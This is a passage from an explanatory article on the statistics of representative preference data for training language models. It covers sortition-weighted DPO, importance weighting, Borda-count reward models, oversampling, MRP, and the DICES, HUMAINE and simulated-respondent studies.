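Sana and colleagues used DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B on four versions of the data. One version, US-Rep, contained only data from the 230 US participants whom PRISM's creators had selected to match census proportions. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each of the 75 principles from Collective Constitutional AI. It then ranked the models' answers to each question five times, with the answers presented in a different random order each time. In the table, a model scores 4 for first place and 0 for last.

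| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Average score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| US-Rep | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| All of PRISM, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | – | – | 1.49 |

Hard Panel beat the model trained on all of PRISM in 61.8% of comparisons and beat US-Rep in 57.6%. Soft Panel beat the model trained on all of PRISM in only 52.0%, with a 95% interval of 50.6% to 53.4%. The methods ranked in the same order for models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters.

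Demographic balance probably doesn't explain most of this. Hard Panel and Soft Panel aim for the same mix of people, so balance alone should have helped them about equally. But both models trained on small datasets beat both models trained on all the raters. The comparison did not include a model trained on 145 raters drawn at random, which would have shown how much of the gain came from using a small dataset.

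The researchers trained every model for 3,538 steps, enough for two passes through the full data but about 20 through the Hard Panel data. Hard Panel and US-Rep changed the model's parameters more than the other two datasets. To test whether this explained the ranking, the researchers retrained on Hard Panel for 2,200 steps and on US-Rep for 2,100, which made the changes similar in size. The ranking stayed the same, and Hard Panel's lead over US-Rep fell only from 0.34 to 0.32. Larger updates are therefore an unlikely explanation, but the shorter Hard Panel run still went through its data about 12 times.

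Hard Panel and Soft Panel both divided by each rater's number of comparisons, while the other two training runs apparently did not. Part of the Panel runs' advantage could therefore also come from giving each person equal influence, whatever their demographics.

The panel was also less American than its target suggests. Only 56 of its 145 members were in PRISM's US sample, and 27 were in the UK one. Their model was closer to an American list of principles than US-Rep's was, but given the panel's makeup, it would be odd if this were because they represent Americans better. Matching on religion, education and employment may have helped, since US-Rep matched only age, gender and ethnicity. The experiment can't separate the effect of this matching from the effects of the other differences.

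Sana and colleagues drew only one panel. Their intervals reflect variation in GPT-5.2's rankings but not how much the result would change with a different panel. A simple random sample of 145 people has a margin of error of 8 points on an evenly split question, so another valid panel could have noticeably different preferences.

GPT-5.2 ranked the same answers five times, and its rankings had an average correlation of 0.78. This shows that the judge was consistent, but no members of the public checked whether its rankings matched their own. The models began without training to follow instructions, so GPT-5.2 may also have ranked a model higher because it had learned to give clearer answers.

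*Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, the ICML 2026 version, adds a second preference dataset and concludes that the benefit is "dataset-dependent". Hard Panel gave the best result on PRISM. Soft Panel was more competitive when restricting the data to one panel meant discarding much higher-quality data. The evidence for discarding 90% of the comparisons therefore comes mainly from PRISM.

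### Why weights can fade during training

In machine learning, multiplying each example's loss by a weight is called importance weighting. The weights change what a model learns when fitting some examples better means fitting others worse. A network flexible enough to fit every example doesn't face this tradeoff. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) tested how the weights affect such networks.

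Researchers trained networks to tell cats from dogs and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relationship to that number. Their effect also faded when the researchers trained BERT, an early language model, to judge whether two sentences had the same meaning. However, the most heavily weighted versions took more than 100 passes to settle, while developers typically trained BERT for three or four.

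The shape of the loss explains this. When the score gap $z$ in favour of the chosen answer is large, the loss is approximately $e^{-z}$. Multiplying it by a weight $a$ gives

$$a\,e^{-z} = e^{-(z-\log a)}$$

A weight of 17 is therefore equivalent to reducing the gap by $\log 17$, or 2.8. That matters when the gap is 3 but hardly at all when it is 30. If the model can fit every example, more training keeps widening the gaps, and the weights gradually lose their effect.

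One result from Byrd and Lipton is especially relevant to skewed rater pools. When they removed some of the images of one class, the networks assigned more test images to the other class, and weighting the remaining images to compensate did not restore the balance. Penalizing large parameter values restored some of the weights' effect, but how much depended on the size of the penalty, which has nothing to do with the population.

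*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a formal explanation. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extended the result to methods that adjust the weights during training, and found that they also produce models close to the unweighted one. Its theory covers models with far more parameters than training examples. Llama 3.1 8B fits that description when trained on PRISM, since it has 8 billion parameters and PRISM supplied 57,750 comparisons.

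Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) replied in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* that the problem comes from the loss, not the size of the network. They proposed a loss that falls more slowly, in proportion to $1/z^{\alpha}$ for a large gap $z$. A weight of $a$ is then equivalent to dividing the gap by $a^{1/\alpha}$, so the weight still has an effect when the gap is large. In image tests, the new loss improved accuracy by up to 9% over the usual one when both used weights. They did not test it on preference data.

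The problem is probably less serious for preference training than these results suggest. Sana and colleagues' Soft Panel model made only two passes through its data, so its gaps had little time to grow. Also, when raters disagree about the same two answers, no model can fit every comparison. The loss is then lowest at a finite gap, such as 0.85 for a 70–30 split, however large the network is. PAIR's simulation had at least nine labels per tweet, many of them conflicting, which may be why the weights worked there.

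The risk is greatest when each prompt has one rater and the developer trains for many passes over the data, because a large network could then memorize every choice, including those of the over-represented group. Community Alignment avoids this for prompts where at least ten people judged the answers. For other datasets, stopping training early is the simplest precaution. Developers can test whether the weights worked by checking the model's predictions for each group on comparisons kept out of training.

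Copying labels has the same limit as weighting, because giving an example a weight of 2 is mathematically the same as including it twice. But copying may work better before that limit. In *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, An, Ying and Zhu (2020) found that resampling, which draws examples from under-represented groups more often, works better than weighting when an optimizer updates the model from small batches of data. Weighting an older rater's comparisons in the invented pool would cause occasional very large updates, whereas drawing them more often spreads the same influence over many smaller ones.

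Normalizing the loss within each batch can also weaken the weights directly. Sana and colleagues divided each batch's weighted loss by the sum of the weights in that batch to keep the updates similar in size. In a batch with one comparison, the weight would cancel out. Their step count implies about 32 comparisons per batch, so only the most heavily weighted comparisons would lose much influence, but this could be one reason Soft Panel gained so little.

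### What a pooled reward model estimates

Even with perfect weights, a single reward model has to combine the preferences of people who disagree. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that such a model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of being preferred to the other answers. The proof assumes that data is unlimited and that every pair of answers is equally likely to appear.

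With two answers, the Borda count gives the same result as a majority vote, but with three or more it can give a different one. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins a majority vote because 60% of people rank it first. If first place earns two points, second place one and third place none, B wins the Borda count with an average of 1.4 points to A's 1.2.

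| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model would give B the highest score, although 60% of people prefer A to B. Without C, A would score highest. The ranking therefore depends on which answers the developer includes, even if the sample of raters is perfect.

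Raters can also exploit the rule. If A's supporters falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and C's would rise to 50%, leaving A first at 60%. Survey weights make this easier for people in small groups because each of their answers counts for more.

The Borda count also omits much of the information about how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises US students on university admissions. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for university, but the information is very valuable to low-income students.

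Suppose including grant information makes an answer worth 1 point less to high-income students and 10 points more to low-income students. If each student's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, high-income students choose the answer with the information 27% of the time, and low-income students almost always choose it. If 80% of the pool is high-income, 42% of choices favour the information. If only 70% of the target population is high-income, survey weights raise this to 49%, and the reward model still scores the answer with the information lower, even though including it would benefit students by an average of 2.3 points.

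The weights have correctly estimated what share of the population's choices favour the information, but the developer has to decide whether that share is the right goal. Maximising average benefit instead better protects a minority with a lot at stake, but it also gives more influence to people with extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model's ranking matches average benefit when people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) proposes a method that works when preferences are spread symmetrically around the average. The admissions example fails this symmetry condition because most students care slightly and a few care a great deal.

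In general, no method can recover average benefit from ordinary comparisons, however many there are. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that DPO doesn't avoid this problem, because removing the separate reward model doesn't determine whose preferences should count.

Asking someone to repeat a comparison several times could help, because a person who always picks one answer probably feels more strongly than one who picks it 60% of the time. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, prove that the number of repeats needed to rank models by average benefit grows only with the logarithm of $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest difference between two models' averages. Halving that difference therefore adds a roughly fixed number of repeats instead of doubling them.

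Their proof assumes that each repeat is an independent choice. Real raters may remember their last answer and repeat it, which would make a weak preference look strong. Existing datasets also contain few repeats. Aiyer and Shao note that Chatbot Arena's January 2024 data had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three votes each on average. Direct ratings, such as PRISM's 1–100 scores, give some information about how strongly people feel, but people use such scales differently.

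A developer can instead keep a single reward model and use it to measure disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that estimate a range of scores for each answer. They used an Anthropic dataset in which raters had judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, and gave the models no labels to distinguish the two. Differences between answers explained 53% of the variation in scores when they trained on the combined data, compared with 89% and 77% when they trained on each kind of judgment separately. The lower figure for the combined data indicated a conflict between the two kinds of judgment.

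The researchers then used the low end of each range as the answer's score, which penalizes answers that some raters would strongly dislike. With the better of two versions, the reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one in 13% of tests designed to trick it, compared with 25% for a standard reward model. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with the standard model's 68%. A wide range can show a developer which prompts people disagree about, but not which people hold each view.

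## Small groups, oversampling and multilevel models

To find out which people hold each view, a developer needs enough raters from every group, but a general sample includes very few from small groups. A group that makes up 2% of the population supplies an average of 20 out of 1,000 randomly chosen raters, and between 12 and 29 in about 95% of samples. If half of the 20 raters prefer answer A, the margin of error is 22 percentage points, so the group's true support for A could be anywhere from 28% to 72%.

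A margin of error of 5 points requires about 385 raters from the group. A sample that kept the population's proportions would need more than 19,000 raters to include that many. Comparing two groups takes even more raters, because with 385 in each, the difference between them has a margin of error of 7 points, and a developer could easily miss a real gap of 5 points.

Members of a small group also differ from one another. Dividing the 20 raters by three age groups and three political groups gives nine cells, with about two people in each. Even if all nine cells are equally common in the population, there is a 64% chance that at least one is empty.

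Larger groups have the same problem once a developer crosses enough traits. Three age groups, four ethnic groups and three political groups make 36 cells, or an average of 28 people per cell in a sample of 1,000. But if 6% of adults are Asian, 30% are under 35 and 30% are Republicans, and these traits are unrelated, the sample would include only about five young Asian Republicans. Adding two genders and four levels of education divides those five people among eight cells, each with about an even chance of being empty.

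### Many judgments from one rater

These margins apply to a single comparison that each rater makes once. Developers usually collect many comparisons from each rater, which adds less information than the number of comparisons suggests. If $R$ raters make $m$ comparisons each, dividing the total by the design effect for clustering gives the effective number of independent judgments:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Rm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

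As before, $\rho$ is the correlation between two choices by the same person. The table uses the earlier value of 0.16 and a more favorable one of 0.05. The dataset sizes come from Zhang and colleagues, who compared their Community Alignment data with PRISM and with HH, Anthropic's early data on helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Raters | Independent judgments if ρ = 0.05 | If ρ = 0.16 |
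|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HH | 169,352 | 115 | 2,300 | 700 |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | 14,600 | 7,300 |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | 55,700 | 20,800 |

HH has six times as many comparisons as PRISM but is equivalent to far fewer independent judgments. The effective number can't exceed $R/\rho$, however many comparisons each person makes, and for HH that limit is 2,300 when $\rho$ is 0.05. HH is already within 30 of the limit, so another million comparisons from the same 115 people would add almost nothing. A group that makes up 2% of the population would have supplied two or three of those people.

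The calculation assumes that every rater in a dataset makes the same number of comparisons. Unequal workloads reduce the effective number of judgments further. If 20 of HH's raters had made 80% of the comparisons, the dataset would be equivalent to only about 600 independent judgments when $\rho$ is 0.05.

These figures describe how precisely a dataset measures a population's general tendency, such as how often people choose cautious answers. They understate that precision for questions on which nearly everyone agrees, because $\rho$ is then close to zero. For example, a reward model can learn from 115 careful people that a clear answer is better than a garbled one.

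Repeated comparisons can help with small groups too. If the 20 raters from the 2% group each make 50 comparisons on different prompts, the margin of error for the group's average choice falls from 22 points to about 6 when $\rho$ is 0.05, or 9 when it is 0.16. But the extra comparisons don't make the estimate for any particular pair of answers more precise, since each person's view of that pair still counts only once.

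### Oversampling and down-weighting

A developer can also oversample a small group, which means recruiting a larger share of raters from it than its share of the population. The extra raters make the estimate for that group more precise. When calculating a figure for the whole population, the developer gives each rater from the group a smaller weight, so that a group making up 2% of the population still counts for 2% of the result.

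If 385 of 1,000 raters come from the small group, for example, each of them gets a weight of 0.052 and everyone else gets 1.59. Leaving out these weights can reverse a result, as in the earlier example of a sample with equal numbers from each group.

Finding people from a rare group costs extra, and oversampling them also makes the overall estimate less precise because fewer raters are left to represent everyone else. The table shows the margins of error for 1,000 total raters when opinion is evenly split in both groups.

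| Raters from the 2% group | Margin for that group (points) | Margin for the whole population (points) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 21.9 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 9.8 | 3.2 |
| 385 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| 500 | 4.4 | 4.3 |

Increasing the group from 20 raters to 100 more than halves its margin of error and barely affects the overall margin. Going from 385 to 500 narrows the group's margin by only 0.6 points and widens the overall margin by almost as much. A moderate oversample is therefore worthwhile even for a developer who mainly wants a single overall figure.

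The conflict becomes harder to avoid as the number of groups grows. A 5-point margin for every group requires 3,850 raters for ten groups and almost 14,000 for the 36 cells above. When there are too many groups to recruit enough raters for each, a developer has to accept wide margins or use information from other groups.

### Partial pooling

A developer with 20 raters from a small group can report the group's own average, which is very noisy, or assume that the group resembles everyone else, which hides any real difference. Partial pooling is a compromise that takes a weighted average of the two:

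$$\hat{p}_g = B_g\,\bar{y}_g + (1-B_g)\,\mu, \qquad B_g = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n_g}$$

Here $\bar{y}_g$ is the average among the group's $n_g$ raters, and $\mu$ is the average across groups. The parameter $\tau$ measures how much groups truly differ, and $\sigma$ measures how much individuals differ within a group. A multilevel model estimates all of these from the data. It gives a group's own average more weight when the group has many raters or when groups differ a lot.

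Suppose that average support for answer A is 45%, that groups typically differ from that average by 8 points, and that 65% of the raters in one group prefer A.

| Raters in the group | Weight on the group's own average | Pooled estimate | Typical error without pooling (points) | With pooling (points) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 34% | 52% | 11.2 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 72% | 59% | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| 385 | 91% | 63% | 2.5 | 2.4 |

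With 20 raters, pooling reduces the typical error by more than 40%, but this is an average over many groups, and estimates for the most unusual ones become less accurate. If 65% of this group really prefer A, repeated samples of 20 would give an average pooled estimate of 52%, 13 points too low. A small group with distinctive preferences will therefore look more like the majority than it is. Developers can avoid this only by recruiting more of its members or by giving the model better information about how the group differs.

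### Multilevel regression and post-stratification

Multilevel regression and post-stratification (MRP) uses partial pooling to estimate preferences in many small cells. The regression pulls each cell's estimate towards the value its traits predict, rather than towards a single overall average. MRP then averages the estimates, weighting each cell by its share of the population.

In the example below, the 2% group supplies 18 younger raters and two older ones. Of these 20 people, 13 prefer A.

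| Cell | Raters | Prefer A in the sample | MRP estimate | Share of population |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Majority, under 55 | 780 | 50% | 50% | 61% |
| Majority, 55 and over | 200 | 35% | 35% | 37% |
| Minority, under 55 | 18 | 61% | 56% | 1.5% |
| Minority, 55 and over | 2 | 100% | 41% | 0.5% |

1. The model learns from the majority that support for A is 50% among younger people and 35% among older ones.
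2. It compares the minority raters with what their ages predict. Their support is 16.5 points higher on average.
3. Because this gap comes from only 20 people, partial pooling keeps 34% of it, or 5.6 points.
4. The model adds 5.6 points to the majority's figure at each age, which gives 56% for younger minority members and 41% for older ones.
5. The developer averages the cells by population share, which gives 52% for the minority and 44% for everyone.

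Ordinary post-stratification would have used the two older minority raters to estimate that 100% of older minority members prefer A, and put the minority's overall support at 71%. MRP replaces that 100% with an estimate based mostly on older members of the majority and younger members of the minority. This works if belonging to the minority shifts preferences by a similar amount at every age, but two raters are too few to show whether it does.

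*Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025), an explainer on statistical adjustment, notes that MRP can use more traits and combinations of traits than standard weighting, but needs traits that strongly predict the answer. That condition is hard to meet for preference data, because demographics only weakly predicted individual judgments in the studies discussed earlier.

### The Xbox election study

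The best-known test of MRP on a skewed volunteer sample is a daily poll of Xbox users during the 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election, reported in *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls* (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, 2015). The poll produced 750,148 interviews with 345,858 people. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of voters, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65% of the sample but 19% of voters. The raw answers pointed to a landslide victory for Mitt Romney, who lost the election.

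The researchers crossed sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote, which gave 176,256 cells with an average of about two respondents each. One multilevel regression estimated the chance that a person in each cell supported either of the two main candidates, and a second estimated the chance that a person who supported one of them supported Barack Obama. The regressions also included each state's result in the previous election, which added information about states with few respondents.

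To weight the cells, the researchers needed to know how common each combination was among voters. The Census Bureau's population survey doesn't record party, so they used exit polls from the 2008 election. These had fewer respondents (101,638) than there were cells, so at least two-fifths of the cells were empty. The researchers also had to assume that the 2012 electorate would have the same make-up as in 2008, but using the older polls meant they could have produced the estimates before the election.

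The day before the vote, the adjusted estimate of Obama's share was within 0.6 points of the result. The average error for individual states was 2.5 points. *The Mythical Swing Voter* (2014), which used the same data, found that the adjusted estimates also followed telephone polls closely during the campaign.

This is impressive evidence that MRP can correct a very skewed sample, but the conditions were unusually favourable. People's 2008 vote and party identification strongly predict their 2012 vote, and no known trait predicts preferences between chatbot answers as well. The sample was also so large that the women in it, only 7% of respondents, numbered about 24,000, whereas 7% of a 1,000-person rater pool is 70 people.

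MRP also assumes, like other kinds of weighting, that participants resemble non-participants in the same cell. *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* (2015), which discusses its authors' own Xbox work, describes opt-in sampling of this kind as lacking a theoretical foundation. Standard errors from such samples therefore have no clear statistical interpretation.

### Safety ratings by combined traits

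In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) planned for small groups from the start. They collected judgments on 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. They aimed for 120 US raters, ten for each combination of three age groups and four ethnic groups. Each rater answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, and a yes to any of them counted as an unsafe verdict.

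The researchers recruited 123 people and removed 19 for poor-quality work. The remaining 104 included 21 Asian, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 25 white and 13 multiracial raters. Ages were less evenly distributed, with 49 raters in Generation Z and only 27 in Generation X or older generations. Every rater judged all 350 conversations, so differences between groups can't come from seeing different material, as they can in PRISM.

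In one of the 350 conversations in DICES, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replied cheerfully. Of the Black raters, 70% judged this unsafe, compared with 36% of the white raters. A dataset with the usual three to five raters per conversation could easily miss such a split. But even though DICES has far more ratings per conversation than most datasets, the 34-point gap has a margin of error of 27 points. Chance alone would produce gaps this large in several of the 350 conversations.

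Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, looked for patterns across all the conversations instead. They added a second set of 990 conversations, rated by people in India and the United States, for a total of 252 raters and about 101,000 ratings. Their multilevel model gave each rater and each conversation its own partially pooled adjustment, to keep a few strict raters or shocking conversations from distorting the comparison between groups. It also let the effect of race or ethnicity vary with gender, age and education.

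Race and ethnicity alone had no clear effect for most groups, but some combinations of traits did. South Asian women were more likely than white raters to judge a conversation unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely to. A developer who combined the two into a single Asian category would average away much of this difference. Younger raters were also more likely to give unsafe verdicts. (One passage of the paper gives the opposite direction for age, but the model's coefficients support this one.)

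The estimates for the smallest groups are much less certain. The model estimated that Indigenous raters had a 20% chance of judging a conversation unsafe when experts considered it benign and a 53% chance when experts considered it extreme. For white raters, the difference was 11 percentage points. Indigenous raters may really be more sensitive to severity, but the sample had only ten of them, and they came from very different peoples, including Native Hawaiians and Mexican Indigenous groups.

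Homan and colleagues also report that having no education beyond high school had a large effect among Indigenous raters. They estimate the effect at 3.1 (95% interval 0.8 to 15.7), where 1 means no difference. Some other combinations of traits have estimates of almost exactly 1 and intervals from about 0.04 to 25, because the data held no information about them and the estimates reflect only the model's starting assumption. The model pooled raters and conversations but only weakly constrained the effects of group traits, so it did little to stabilize the estimates for small groups.

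The model explained about 60% of the variation in ratings whether or not it included combinations of traits. As with demographics in general, a combination of traits can matter for the people who have it and still add almost nothing to the average prediction.

The variation between raters also gives a rough estimate of clustering. It implies a correlation of about 0.28 between two ratings by the same person on the model's underlying scale, or 0.18 for an evenly split yes-or-no judgment. With a correlation of 0.18, DICES's 36,400 ratings of the 350 conversations provide less information than 600 independent ratings would. The correlation may be lower for preference comparisons, because a strict rater can call every conversation unsafe but still has to choose between two answers. Homan and colleagues recommend that researchers with limited budgets use more raters and give each fewer items.

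### HUMAINE

HUMAINE, the comparison of 28 chatbots described in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, combines oversampling, a multilevel model and a population adjustment. The researchers recruited 10 groups in the United States and 12 in the United Kingdom, each defined by a single trait, such as being Black or supporting the Green Party. They collected between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons for each group, so groups that make up a small share of the population had about as much data as large ones.

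Participants chose a subject and typed messages that went to two anonymous chatbots at once. After at least three exchanges, they picked the better chatbot or declared a tie on each of five measures, including an overall verdict. The dataset's 119,890 judgments appear to come from about 24,000 conversations, or roughly one for each of the 23,404 participants. If so, clustering by rater is a much smaller problem than in HH.

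The statistical model extends Bradley–Terry to allow for ties and differences between groups. For a given rater, chatbot A's advantage over chatbot B is

$$\eta = (\theta_A - \theta_B) + \frac{u_A - u_B}{\sqrt{3}}$$

where $\theta$ is a chatbot's baseline score and $u$ is the sum of its adjustments for the rater's age, ethnic and political groups. The probabilities of each result are then

$$P(A\text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{\eta}}{e^{\eta}+e^{-\eta}+\nu}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{e^{\eta}+e^{-\eta}+\nu}$$

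where a larger $\nu$ means more ties. Suppose that $\nu$ is 0.22 and A's baseline is 0.1 higher than B's. Without any group adjustments, A wins 50% of comparisons, loses 41% and ties the rest. If an older rater's adjustments favour B by 0.35 in total, $\eta$ becomes –0.1, and A wins 41% and loses 50%.

The model partially pools these adjustments, starting from the assumption that groups differ very little. Averaging them by population share then gives less influence to the groups that the researchers oversampled. A chatbot's final score is the expected number of points it would earn if it were compared once with every other chatbot, with half a point for a tie.

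Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28. The average rank shifts mentioned earlier were 2.8 places for age, 1.5 for politics and 1.3 for ethnicity. Many lower-ranked chatbots had nearly equal scores, so small differences could move them several places. Some of the shifts for politics and ethnicity may therefore be random error.

Participants also chose their own subjects, most often health. If older people chose different subjects, some of the age difference could reflect the chatbots' strengths on those subjects rather than a difference in taste. The researchers recorded each conversation's subject but did not adjust the rankings for it.

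The model assumes that group effects add together. To test this, the researchers compared how often people with each combination of two traits declared a tie with the rate predicted from the two traits separately. Interactions between traits accounted for 7–41% of the variation in tie rates in the United States and 29–50% in the United Kingdom.

The differences behind these percentages are mostly small. In the United States, no combination was more than 2 points from its predicted tie rate, and random error alone would be about 2.3 points in the smallest cell, which had 170 observations. The largest British difference was 8.5 points, for a combination of politics and ethnicity, but one such cell, Black supporters of Reform UK, had only 26 observations. Tie rates also measure how decisive people are, not which chatbot they prefer, so the check is weak evidence for or against the additive model.

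The researchers kept the additive model partly because they had too little data for a more detailed one. When they crossed all three traits, the median cell had 105 observations and 47% of cells had fewer than 100. Even more than 23,000 participants are too few to learn much about combinations of three traits across 28 chatbots.

The population adjustment is also less certain for politics, because a census doesn't record party affiliation. The researchers work for Prolific, which supplied the participants and sells access to others like them, so they have a commercial interest in showing that the mix of raters matters. They have released the data for others to check.

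### Filling small cells with simulated people

Some researchers hope to get around the shortage of raters by asking a language model to answer as a member of the missing group. *PRISM-X* (2026) tests this idea by giving GPT-4o the demographics and self-described values of a PRISM participant. The simulated participant ranks four chatbots after either reading the real person's conversations or holding new ones.

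A developer can make a simulated sample as large as they like, but this does not make it more accurate. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) points out that such data involve neither a sampling process nor a real response process. Asking the same model 10,000 times reduces random variation in its output but does not correct its mistakes about the group.

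Aggregate results can still look good. In *Prompts to Proxies*, Wang, Khoo and Wang (2026) created a varied set of simulated respondents and weighted them to match real answers from Pew's panel. Across 14 surveys, the mean squared error on held-out questions was 0.014, and each survey cost about 80 cents. If the errors are in shares of respondents, the typical error is about 12 percentage points. The method needs real answers from the target population to set the weights, so it can't replace them for a group with hardly any.

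Estimates for small cells depend on accurate differences between groups, which simulated respondents reproduce less well. Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* compared US adults' answers with those a language model predicted from the same people's demographics. The adults' answers were collected after a call for questions in December 2025. The table shows some of the results.

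| Answer | Group | Real people | Simulated |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Rarely unplugs from digital devices | Democrats | 31% | 7% |
| | Republicans | 24% | 47% |
| Usually finds healthcare easy to get | Income under $50,000 | 33% | 0% |
| | Income over $150,000 | 34% | 96% |
| A degree is extremely important for jobs | Black adults | 30% | 0% |
| | White adults | 16% | 0% |

The simulation reversed the difference between the parties, greatly exaggerated a small income difference, and removed the difference between Black and white adults. On the last question, it gave "somewhat important" for every person, although only 43% of real respondents chose that answer. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a financial interest in this result, but other studies have found similar problems.

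*An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) found that models gave the same viewpoint on half of the questions tested, whatever the simulated person's demographics. Chen (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, compared four language models with simpler statistical methods on American social attitudes and on values across countries. None predicted individuals' answers better than the best statistical method, and all four did much worse than it on values across countries. A developer with some real data would therefore do better to fit an ordinary statistical model, such as the one in MRP, than to ask a chatbot to answer for the missing people.

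Giving the model more information about a person helps somewhat. Jia and colleagues simulated members of the Dutch LISS panel and matched the real distribution of answers more closely when they supplied relevant earlier answers as well as demographics. Accuracy was similar across ages and genders, which is evidence against a general bias towards the majority. But the simulated panel largely failed to reproduce the clusters of people with similar answers. Earlier answers are available only for people whom researchers have already surveyed, and the study did not compare accuracy across ethnic groups.

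*Necessary for What?* (2026) cites less encouraging evidence, in which simulated people built from hundreds of a real person's answers responded much like those built from demographics alone. It also cites studies in which models relied on demographic identity more than people's real opinions justify and produced stereotypes. Describing a group in the prompt can therefore make the answers less accurate for that group. According to *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026), earlier research found that the benefit of such descriptions was fragile and depended on how researchers measured it.

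A safer approach is to use simulated answers to supplement real ones. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) combines imperfect simulated ratings with human ratings in this way. In a simplified version, the developer simulates an answer for everyone in the group, then uses the real raters to measure and remove the simulation's error:

$$\hat{p} = \lambda\,\bar{s} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - \lambda s_i)$$

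Here $\bar{s}$ is the average simulated answer across the group, and $y_i$ and $s_i$ are the real and simulated answers of rater $i$. $\lambda$ sets how much the estimate relies on the simulation. If the $n$ raters are a random sample of the group, the estimate is correct on average even when the simulation is badly wrong. The method also allows for raters who drop out or differ from the target population. The paper's test on PRISM used language models to generate the "human" ratings too, so the test on DICES is more realistic.

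The gain depends on $r$, the correlation between real and simulated answers within the group. With the best choice of $\lambda$, $n$ real raters become as informative as $n/(1-r^2)$ raters would be without the simulated answers. If $r$ is 0.3, the 20 raters from the 2% group are as informative as 22. Even if $r$ is 0.7, they are only as informative as 39, about a tenth of the 385 needed for a 5-point margin of error.

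## Cost, and why convenience samples remain the norm

The best-documented early preference datasets came from workforces of fewer than 385 raters, so they could not have included a sample of that size from even one small group. Developers chose these raters for the quality of their work rather than to represent a population.

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), OpenAI hired and trained its own raters. The 21 who answered a voluntary survey came from various backgrounds but were more likely to be white and American. The researchers wrote that a model's raters should include members of the groups it will affect.

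OpenAI later used preference comparisons to train InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors from the freelance marketplace Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. OpenAI tested applicants on how well they identified harmful answers and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different demographic groups. Of the contractors who later answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, according to *Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* (2024).

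The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Ranking four answers gives six comparisons, so the dataset's 33,000 prompts would give at least 198,000 comparisons, or about 5,000 per contractor.

Most of Anthropic's early data came from an even smaller group. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, first invited US workers with a "master" qualification on Mechanical Turk. About 20 of them produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers reviewed these workers' conversations with the model and kept those whose writing was most sophisticated and varied. They did not select workers for agreeing with Anthropic's judgments, and later found that workers and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time.

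### Who supplies preference data now

Lambert reports that professional workforces now produce the preference data for the most popular models. Developers usually hire them through data vendors. A smaller contract costs about $500,000 and lasts six weeks. The developer and vendor agree on detailed instructions, and the vendor delivers comparisons in weekly batches. Developers have to book mathematics and coding specialists weeks ahead.

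Companies also collect judgments from their customers by showing two answers side by side or offering thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. These judgments cost very little and come from real users, but only from those who choose to respond. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, relies on visitors who are self-selected and anonymous, so nobody can weight their votes by age or education.

AI judges supply many of the remaining comparisons. Lambert advises teams new to RLHF to try AI feedback first and expects most to add human feedback as they grow.

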